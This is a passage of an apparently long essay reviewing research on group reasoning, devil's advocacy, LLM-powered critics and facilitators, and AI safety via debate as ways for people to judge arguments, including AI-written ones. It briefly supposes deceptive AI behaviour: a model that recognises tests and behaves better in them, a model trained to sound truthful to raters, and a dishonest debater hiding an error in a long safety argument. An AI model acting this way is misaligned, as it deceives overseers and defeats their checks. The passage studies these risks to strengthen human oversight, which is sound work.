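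Extra time may explain part of the difference, because the discussion groups spent longer on each problem. Lovrec also had no comparison group that worked alone throughout, so some of the improvement in both columns may come from practice. Even in the discussion groups, when only one of the three members had the right answer at first, at least one member was still wrong afterwards in 18 of 31 cases.

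People can also learn from each other without cooperating. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, replaced face-to-face discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, and participants learned as much as in ordinary groups. The researchers attribute this to pooled information and feedback from payoffs. Payoffs can only give such feedback when somebody already knows the right answer.

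### What makes an answer demonstrable

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin arranged group problems on a continuum. At one end are "intellective" problems, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and at the other are "judgmental" ones, such as matters of taste or value, which don't. The easier it is to demonstrate an answer, the fewer supporters it needs at the outset. One is enough for a logic puzzle, whereas on a typical judgmental question about two-thirds of the group must already agree. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) set out four conditions for demonstrability:

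1. The members share a system of concepts and agree on its rules, as they do in arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to solve the problem.
3. Those who are wrong understand the system well enough to recognise the right answer when somebody explains it.
4. The person who is right has the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

The Wason task meets all of these conditions once somebody has seen why the 7 matters. The stamp problem seems to fail the fourth. In a study by Levin and Druyan (1993), 13-year-olds gave more wrong answers to a physics problem after discussing it. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which they had presumably never encountered. Trouche and colleagues use the conditions to explain such exceptions, and their explanations are plausible, but there is a danger of calling a problem demonstrable only after the correct answer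 has prevailed. The conditions are more useful when applied before the discussion starts.

Group discussion can work badly even for problems in formal logic, which look like ideal cases for it. Massolo and Traversi asked 115 Argentine students whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. The students judged the arguments alone and then in 24 groups of four or five. Half of the arguments were valid, and half had a conclusion that people found believable.

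| Judged correctly | Alone | In groups |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 83% | 98% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 63% | 88% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 51% | 44% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 88% | 83% |

Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 78%, entirely because groups did better on valid arguments. They did slightly worse than individuals on invalid ones, though those differences could be due to chance. Averaged over the rows, acceptance rose from 73% to 93% for valid arguments and from about 30% to 36% for invalid ones. This raises d′ from 1.1 to 1.8, so groups were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. But they also became more willing to accept arguments in general, so they caught no more of the invalid ones than people working alone.

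This result is discouraging for anyone who wants discussion to catch flawed AI arguments. The invalid arguments with believable conclusions are the closest match to a plausible but broken AI text, and groups accepted more than half of them. When only one member had judged an argument correctly beforehand, the group got it right 27% of the time, and most of the failures involved an argument of this type. This may be because invalidity is harder to demonstrate than validity. A student can show that an argument is valid by going through it step by step, but to show that it is invalid she has to invent a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

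### Groups that agree too soon

In a later chapter, Moshman grants that groups can be less rational than their members. This can happen when the evidence is scattered, so that nobody has the answer to begin with. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates, Ames and Baker. Ames has three strengths, all known to everyone. Baker has six, but each person knows about only two, and no two people know about the same ones. Everyone arrives preferring Ames by three strengths to two, although Baker would win by six to three if they pooled what they knew.

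Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985) and found that groups tend to talk about what everybody already knows. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Process gains in group decision making*, describe hidden profiles as tasks on which groups could outperform individuals, so discussion should be most useful here.

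Groups often waste this potential. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 such studies from 25 years of research. *Quality of group decisions by board members* reports their findings that groups often fail to share what only one member knows and tend to stick with the option most members preferred beforehand.

Part of the problem is that more people can mention a shared fact. If each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all three comes up 1 − 0.6^3 = 78% of the time, and a fact known to only one person comes up 40% of the time. This is the truth-wins formula again, but here it favours information everyone already has. Repeating that information makes things worse. Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek (2003) found that people were more likely to switch from the inferior option to the better one when the discussion did not repeat shared information.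 And since everyone already prefers Ames, nobody has to defend the choice.

Reviewers of a long AI report could easily end up in this position. Three reviewers might each find a different weak step, decide that one weak step isn't fatal, and plan to approve the report. If they start by sharing their verdicts, they may see that they agree and never learn that the report has three weak steps.

Early agreement can also make a group's opinion more extreme, an effect known as group polarisation. Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, attribute it to the myside bias, which nobody checks when everyone agrees. They wouldn't call such a discussion deliberation, because they reserve the word for exchanges in which people weigh arguments on both sides and are open to being persuaded by either. This comes close to making deliberation successful by definition, although anyone can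 find out before a meeting whether the members disagree.

Much of the research on group shifts concerns risk. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* covers 126 results from 33 articles and finds that groups tend overall to take more risks than individuals, after five decades of mixed findings. A shift is not necessarily a mistake, because the group may already have been leaning the right way. When groups judge arguments, though, polarisation would mostly change how readily they accept them. A panel that began by distrusting AI-written arguments would reject more of them after discussion, including sound ones, and one that began by trusting them would accept more, including flawed ones.

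On judgmental questions, the larger side usually prevails. Massolo and Traversi's second experiment showed that this can happen even on questions of pure logic. They kept the logical forms from the first experiment but gave 111 other students arguments about abortion. Groups were again more accurate than individuals (77% against 67%), but the majority's initial view now described their decisions better than "truth wins" did. The same rules of logic applied, but the topic apparently made the students less willing or less able to use them on each other. It may also matter that 92% of the students were on the same side of the abortion debate, which left most groups with little disagreement.

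### Logical slips and doubtful premises

These results suggest that a group's chances of spotting the flaw in a philosophical argument depend on where the flaw is. The flaw in the Aunt Dahlia argument is easy to demonstrate, because a reader who sees it only has to ask the others whether "every one of her beliefs" includes her moral beliefs. Anybody who accepts ordinary logic can work out the rest in a minute or so. It should also be easy to show others that a word changes its meaning halfway through an argument, or that a "some" turns into "all".

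A reader may have good grounds for doubting the premise that a perfect computer copy of someone's mind would be the same person, but she and her colleagues share no set of rules that would settle the matter. Her colleagues can understand her objection and still find the premise plausible. Laughlin's first condition is not met, so the group will probably adopt the view most of its members already held.

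The difference could be large. Suppose each of five readers has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw. If it is a slip that one reader can demonstrate to the rest, the group should catch it 67% of the time. If it is a doubtful premise and the group follows the majority, at least three readers have to notice it independently, which happens about 6% of the time. A single reader would do better than the group. (Both figures assume that nobody talks the others into a mistaken objection.)

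Mercier and Landemore are more hopeful about contested questions. They think findings from logic puzzles partly carry over to politics, as long as some political answers are better than others. But an answer can be better without anyone being able to show that it is, and groups seem to need to be shown. Still, raters in the study by Cooper and colleagues largely agreed on how strong a critique was even when they disagreed about its conclusion. A group might therefore be able to agree on whether an objection has any force while still disagreeing about the premise.

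Even the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick relies on a premise that people can doubt, that everybody is either married or unmarried. One member of the Swiss group that Trouche and colleagues left out of their count had found the standard answer alone. In discussion, however, the group pointed out that widowers and people in civil unions might not clearly fit either category, and it did not answer "yes". The researchers thought this position was defensible and could not decide whether to score the group as right or wrong.

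## Does appointing someone to argue the other side help?

When a group agrees too soon, nobody defends another answer. One remedy is to appoint someone to do so. For centuries the Catholic Church appointed an official, nicknamed the devil's advocate, to argue against candidates for sainthood. Organisations have since turned the idea into two procedures, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry.

Richard Mason, a management researcher, proposed dialectical inquiry in 1969 as a way to expose hidden assumptions in a company's plans. Devil's advocacy owes much of its popularity to the psychologist Irving Janis. In 1972 he wrote about "groupthink", in which the members of a close group care so much about staying united that they stop examining their plans. One of his main cases was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He recommended that at least one member play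 devil's advocate whenever a group meets to weigh policies.

### Criticising a plan or building a rival one

Both procedures begin with one person or subgroup writing down a recommendation and the facts and assumptions behind it. In devil's advocacy, a second person or subgroup looks for everything wrong with the recommendation, without having to suggest anything better. The first side revises it and hands it back, and this continues until both sides can accept it. In dialectical inquiry, the second side replaces the main assumptions with plausible opposites and uses the same facts to build a rival recommendation. The two sides debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep, then work out a recommendation from those.

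If an AI-written report recommended releasing a new model because it answered honestly in 500 tests, a devil's advocate might ask whether the model had anything to gain by lying in any of the tests. Dialectical inquiry takes more work. The critic might assume that the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, and argue from the same 500 results that the company should wait. Cosier points out that only dialectical inquiry requires a specific alternative, and suggests that people may be able to get its benefits without one.

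Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups analyse a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, in which members discuss the case until they can all accept a decision. The case had no answer key, so judges rated the groups' written work. They rated the recommendations and assumptions from both dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy higher than those from consensus, and the assumptions from dialectical inquiry higher than those from devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and readier to accept their group's decision.

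Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either procedure produced better work than their average member, whereas consensus groups did not. Beating the average member is a much lower standard than "truth wins", which requires a group to do as well as its best member.

Researchers have disagreed about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments with a business simulation, in which dialectical inquiry did best on long-term planning and left participants more satisfied than consensus did. Schweiger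 and Finger (1984) suspected that the order in which people received the material affected some results, and they doubted that earlier experimenters had carried out either procedure properly.

*A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) tried to settle the dispute by pooling the studies. For anyone deciding whether to appoint a critic at all, the comparison with having no critic is more useful. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 review of research on devil's advocacy found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people without one. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, say that both techniques improve on the "expert" approach, in which staff specialists prepare an analysis and a proposal and nobody formally opposes them. These findings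 are encouraging for someone who receives a single AI-written report, because they are in much the same position.

Still, ratings of what a group wrote can't show whether the group has become better at telling good plans from bad ones. A devil's advocate has to attack both, and may only make the group more suspicious of every plan.

### Role-played and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an assigned devil's advocate can replace someone who sincerely disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant favoured low compensation in a legal case and read prewritten arguments attributed to three other people. Two of them agreed with the participant, and the third, person B, either agreed or argued for high compensation. The researchers told some participants that B believed in high compensation, and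 others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in how participants responded had to come from what they believed about B.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate in an earlier study seemed mainly to make people shore up the view they already had, judging by the thoughts they listed afterwards. Participants in that study did not know what the advocate really thought, which might have been the problem. The researchers therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to hold the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three, even the advocate who agreed with the assigned position.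 Being given the role therefore seems to weaken the effect of an opinion that the advocate really holds.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members had preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they favour, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did. The researchers identified confidence as an important part of the explanation. Presumably, people who discover that a colleague disagrees become less sure of themselves and so more interested in information that contradicts their view.

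Disagreement also helps when there is a right answer to find. In Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues' *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates, and each member had only some of the decisive facts. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start rarely chose the right one. Groups that started out divided did better, even when no member had preferred the right candidate. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, devil's advocacy led to better decisions on this kind of task than free discussion did, although it caused more personal friction and may help less when the decisive facts are harder to bring together.

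A critic's sincerity can matter even when the criticism is the same. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you cannot argue with someone who is pretending. A pretender has no view to give up, so refuting them achieves little. Sincere dissent also breaks a majority's unanimity, which Nemeth thinks frees others to think for themselves even if the dissenter is wrong.

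A further reason is that sincere disagreement is evidence. If a competent colleague reads an AI-written argument and rejects it, the argument may well be flawed. If she was assigned to reject it, her rejection isn't evidence of a flaw, and readers can reasonably worry less about it. Her arguments still deserve attention, because their quality doesn't depend on whether she believes them. Readers may ignore them anyway, and a group that has listened to a devil's advocate may also feel that it has heard the other side.

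These findings don't contradict the older ones, because a devil's advocate can be better than no critic and still be worse than a colleague who really disagrees. If people can choose their reviewers, they should probably look for some who already doubt the conclusion. Assigning a devil's advocate makes more sense when everybody agrees.

### A machine that always objects

A language model can play devil's advocate so that no group member has to risk their standing among colleagues by doing it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tried this with 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The real outcomes were known, so the predictions could be scored.

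Group members first made their own predictions and then saw one from an AI system called RiskComp. They discussed the case by text, and the majority of their final predictions counted as the group's decision. The researchers had deliberately excluded Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences from RiskComp's training data. In the cases they chose for the experiment, RiskComp's predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others.

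In most groups a second model, GPT-3.5, joined the discussion as a devil's advocate. It challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the view most members had started with. One version posted three short criticisms, only at the beginning. The other checked each message in the chat and questioned any argument for the position it was challenging.

Of the four kinds of advocate that Chiang and colleagues tested, only the interactive one that challenged RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points. It only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and with four kinds tested, one result like this could easily be luck. The advocates that challenged the majority had no clear effect on accuracy.

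It matters whether these groups followed RiskComp more selectively or simply followed it less. Suppose an AI system is right in a share p of cases, and groups become less likely to follow it by an amount d, whether it is right or wrong. They lose pd where it was right and gain (1 − p)d where it was wrong, so their accuracy changes by

(1 − 2p)d

RiskComp was right in about 56% of cases. If groups had followed it ten percentage points less often, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would have fallen by a little over one point. Their accuracy rose instead, mostly on the kinds of defendant that RiskComp predicted better, where indiscriminate distrust would have lowered it more. This suggests that groups became more selective about when to follow RiskComp. The direct measures don't confirm this, though, because this advocate did not significantly change how often groups followed RiskComp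 when it was right or when it was wrong.

Because the advocate opposed RiskComp every time, the groups couldn't treat an objection as a sign that RiskComp was wrong. They could learn only from the content of the objections and the discussion that followed. Some of the objections were good. In one group, a version that posted its criticisms at the start raised the question of whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, which was the flaw the researchers had built in. But the advocate had no information about RiskComp's training data and couldn't pursue the point. It also repeated itself, and one participant suggested letting "the devil dance by its own". GPT-3.5 was far weaker than current models, which would probably raise better objections.

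Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lower than people in any other condition did. They also found their teammates' information less useful than people without an advocate did (3.8 against 4.4 out of 5). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussions uncomfortable. If so, an organisation that chose its review procedure by reviewers' own ratings might well drop the one that improved accuracy.

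### Bringing a group to agreement

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, in a broader role. They had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, and at first each member's information favoured a different candidate. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 monitored the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when people seemed to agree too quickly. It messaged individuals privately in half of these groups and everybody at once in the other half. The researchers did not give it the facts about the candidates or tell it which was best.

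All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%), and in 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either kind of facilitator. That is a large improvement, and the task had a definite answer. However, a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the facilitated groups reached unanimity much more often, whichever candidate they chose. The odds ratios in the paper imply the numbers of unanimous groups in the first row below, and the last two rows are calculated from those numbers.

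| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups, out of 46 | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

A unanimous decision was hardly more likely to be right with a facilitator than without one, so facilitation seems to have helped mainly by turning split votes into agreement. This may be a gain for a hiring committee, which has to choose somebody. But reviewers of an AI-written argument may be better off with a split vote than with a unanimous mistake, because the split shows that somebody had doubts.

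Some of the improvement may still have come from better reasoning. When the facilitator wrote to everybody, groups mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. It is unclear how much the devil's advocacy contributed, because nearly all participants also received summaries and many received prompts to speak. The task was also a poor test of devil's advocacy, because the members' information already led them to favour different candidates. Córdova and colleagues say it is an open question whether such a facilitator would help where there is no correct answer.

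### Feeling heard

Other researchers have used language models to make it easier for a junior person to disagree, and have mostly measured how people felt. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a safe choice, while the junior's favoured a bold one. Everybody believed that the seniors could also decide whether the junior would receive a bonus.

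Each group made one decision without AI and another with it, choosing a team leader in one task and a contractor in the other. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the rest, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) had proposed this arrangement as a way to let people dissent without exposing themselves. Juniors gave these average ratings on seven-point scales:

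| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

With counterarguments alone, juniors felt less isolated and more satisfied, but no safer. The relay made them feel more isolated, less satisfied and less safe. In interviews, some juniors said they had expected the AI to get their opinions taken seriously, but then saw the seniors ignore them. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The relay had made the views of the one sincere dissenter in each group look like the output of an AI assigned to object.

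Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, conclude that neither kind of AI support was enough to change the groups' decisions, which matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across all conditions. Neither task had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the seniors should have given way or whether the model's objections made the groups more discerning. It does show that those objections can make a junior colleague feel less alone.

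The experiment behind the result for counterarguments probably includes the same twelve groups as an earlier experiment with 48 people, reported by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*. The earlier experiment also found greater satisfaction and no significant change in how safe people felt, and the juniors' safety ratings with the AI have the same mean (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) in both papers. If the groups are the same, the finding rests on twelve juniors and still needs a replication.

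## Does reading two AI systems argue against each other help a human judge?

In a debate between AI systems, each side wins only by persuading a judge that the other is wrong, so training can reward the better critic even though neither side is sincere. An assigned critic, by contrast, has little to gain from making the criticism good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Someone who can't tell whether a long answer is right might still be able to tell who won an argument about it. A debate also exposes a reader with no opinion of her own to disagreement, which makes people critical, according to the argumentative theory.

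### The debate game

Both systems receive the same question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one system has no reply that could change the judge's mind. A complete case for either place would be an enormous tree of points and replies, but the debate follows a single branch, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If both sides choose their best reply every time, that branch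 should have the same winner as the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can't evaluate a professional's move in the board game Go, but can watch two professionals finish the game and count the score.

The advantage over reading a single argument is easier to see in symbols. Write H for the judge, who reads a question q and an argument x and either accepts or rejects. An AI system working alone succeeds if

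∃x H(q, x)

which means that there is some argument the judge accepts. A bad argument that fools the judge is enough. If an opponent can answer with y, the system needs

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

or an argument that the judge still accepts whatever the opponent replies. Further rounds add further layers of "there is" and "for every". In complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources it takes to solve them, a judge limited to quick calculations can check the answers to problems in a class called NP. With perfect play over many rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is a much larger class.

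The theorem assumes that the judge gets the last, simple step right and that the opponent can find the damaging reply. For human judges, Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

### One session, round by round

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, held debates about science fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, one of them right, but never the story. A session went like this:

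1. The judge read the question and said how likely each answer was.
2. Two debaters, who had the story in front of them, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Each could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine.
3. The judge commented, asked questions, updated the probabilities and chose whether to stop or continue.
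4. Each debater replied in turn. The judge saw the replies only when both were ready, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeated until the judge stopped.

The judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Someone who said 50% and stopped at the first opportunity would score −1. Leaving aside the small charge for extra rounds, giving 90% to the right answer would score −0.15, while giving 90% to the wrong one would score −3.32. Judges therefore had a good reason to admit when they weren't sure.

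In consultancy, the judge talks to a single consultant, who argues for one of the two answers, chosen by coin toss. The consultant can write twice as much per turn as a debater, so a round allows as much text as a round of debate. This is a harsh comparison, since the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it to represent the worst case of an AI system that has learned to sound truthful to the people who rate it. A person reading a single AI-written report is in a similar position, though the chance that the report is wrong is rarely exactly one half.

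### Experiments with stories

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words and to pick out supporting passages. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the whole story, and three workers judged each question. Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the selected passages, and adding the arguments brought no clear gain.

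The opposing writers had not responded to each other, which might have been why their arguments didn't help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. People still performed about as well without the arguments as with them.

Michael and colleagues got a better result a year later, when they hid the story altogether from their human judges. Most of their human debaters came from a university debating team, and GPT-4 replaced the debaters in some sessions.

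| | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 154 | 84% |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% |

The ten-point gain with human debaters is only just significant (p = 0.04). The comparison is also confounded, because the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began, and the participants changed over that time.

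Judges were no more accurate after reading a debate between two GPT-4 debaters than after hearing from a single GPT-4 consultant. This was apparently because they could usually spot GPT-4's false arguments without an opponent's help. They were right 87% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time.

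Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) later used stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges who could not read the story reached 88% accuracy after debates, against a naive baseline of 60%. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, as the proposal predicts. Because the 60% baseline did not come from consultancy, the 28-point gap isn't comparable with the ten points in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

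These experiments are outdated as tests of AI debaters, because current models argue far better than GPT-4 did. A current model acting as a consultant would probably mislead judges more often, which would leave more for an opponent to correct. But in a debate, the model defending the wrong answer would also be more persuasive.

Hiding the story from judges probably explains much of the change from no benefit to a clear one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three explanations that Michael and colleagues gave: their judges could not read the story at all, the debates could run longer, and the judges could ask questions. The questions seem the least likely explanation, since Khan and colleagues found that they made no significant difference. Debate's advantage also shrinks when the judge can see the passage.

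This makes the results hard to carry over to philosophy. In a debate about a hidden story, one side can win by quoting a line that the other side left out, and the judge knows that the line is real. Irving and colleagues recognise that debate depends on such evidence, and remark that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Readers of a philosophical argument usually have all of it in front of them, and no hidden sentence will settle whether a perfect computer copy of someone's mind would be the same person. A debate about this could easily end on a premise that one side defends as obvious and the other rejects as absurd, without reaching a statement simple enough for the judge to get right, which the debate game requires.

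### Claims that judges already had opinions about

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong prior opinions, unlike a character in an obscure science fiction story. They surveyed 650 Americans about the origin of the virus, the vaccines and masks, and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

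The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Even someone with broadly correct views about masks could get this wrong. Judges first said whether a claim was true or false and how confident they were. After three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, they judged the claim again. The models could cite web pages, including misleading ones, but the judges could not read the underlying articles. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

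| Correct judgements | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges ended up ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Mainstream judges and sceptics both improved by about seven points after debate, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the sceptics' figure could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues stress the larger advantage for mainstream judges, which is a little misleading about who gained from debate. The difference between the groups is also uncertain, because a direct test of whether prior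 belief changed the advantage of debate was not significant (p = 0.13).

The consultancy results show what happens when a reader hears only one side. Adding up the published figures gives the share of judges who agreed with the consultant before and after the conversation:

| | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant defending the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant defending the wrong answer | 39% | 63% |

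Judges followed the consultant much more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their d′ for telling right consultants from wrong ones rose only from 0.58 to 0.67, so consultancy mostly lowered their threshold for accepting the consultant's answer. Debate improved their discrimination more, with d′ rising from about 0.67 to 1.05 if judges had no general leaning towards "true" or "false".

Debate worked better than consultancy for mainstream judges almost entirely because fewer of them abandoned right answers. They switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, and from wrong to right in about 15% of each. Judges who started confident show the same pattern. Of those who were confidently right, 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 27% after a consultancy. Of those who were confidently wrong, a third corrected themselves after a debate and 42% after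 a consultancy, though that difference could easily be chance. Hearing an opposing argument seems to have protected judges from a misleading adviser more than it helped them correct their own mistakes.

Judges remained overconfident. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, barely better than that, and 0.335 after consultancy.

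The order of the experiment may have favoured debate. Every judge did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then invited only 51 of the 68 back for the debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Those 51 also had more practice by then. Before hearing any arguments, they were only about two points more accurate than the consultancy group, so the researchers had not simply picked people who already knew the answers. But thoughtful people may well benefit more from a debate, and a fair test would have assigned judges at random.

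The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of climate claims and reports a 4 to 10 point advantage for debate over consultancy across COVID-19 and climate. The advantage on COVID-19 was already 10 points, so it was presumably smaller on climate.

This is the best evidence here that debate can help people who come to a question with firm opinions. Still, the claims were contested only among the public. Each had an answer that experts could look up, and a debater could support it with journal findings. Two systems debating whether it is wrong to create a digital mind would have few such findings to cite, and nobody could score the judge's verdict afterwards. Michael and colleagues likewise warn that debate may work differently on political and ethical questions.

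### When neither side can find the error

A liar might also win by making an argument so long that the opponent can't find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which length does no harm. One system, Alice, claims to know how many prime numbers are below a very large number. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about the lower half of the range or the upper half. Her opponent, Bob, points to the half with the mistake. Alice splits that half in two, Bob points again, and eventually they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. For a range of a thousand numbers, this takes only ten rounds, because halving a thousand ten times leaves about one.

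But Bob has to know which half contains the mistake. Suppose Alice presents a thousand-step argument that an AI system is safe. Bob has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but every step looks plausible to him. If he guesses at each halving, his chance of finding the bad step is 1 in 2^10, or about 0.1%. If any guess is wrong, he ends up challenging a good step and loses. Alice may not know where the mistake is either, in which case questioning her won't help.

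Rejecting any long argument whose critic insists that something is wrong somewhere would only make the judge more suspicious, because a dishonest critic can say this about a sound argument just as easily.

Theorists have tried to change the rules of debate so that the honest side has less work to do. In the original framework, the honest side might need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, that could be the difference between 50² = 2,500 steps and 2^50, about a million billion. This makes the truth easier to defend, but it doesn't directly help a critic who can't find someone else's mistake.

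Brown-Cohen, Irving and others proposed "prover-estimator debate" in 2025 to address that problem. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives a probability for each without having to say which is false. In the safety example, Bob could then say that each of the thousand steps is very likely true but that all of them together are not. If every step had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, there would be only a 37% chance that all thousand were right. The guarantee depends on the argument being stable, which roughly means that small changes in these probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Philosophical arguments may often be unstable, since a slight doubt about one premise can defeat the whole argument.

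Michael and colleagues suggest a more modest fallback, in which a judge who can't follow the dispute at least says she is unsure. That would prevent a confident mistake, provided judges can tell when they don't understand. Their judges could only partly do this, since they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure after a debate between people. These stories were also short enough for a skilled debater to search, so the experiment provides little evidence about arguments in which nobody can find the flaw.

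### Weak models as judges

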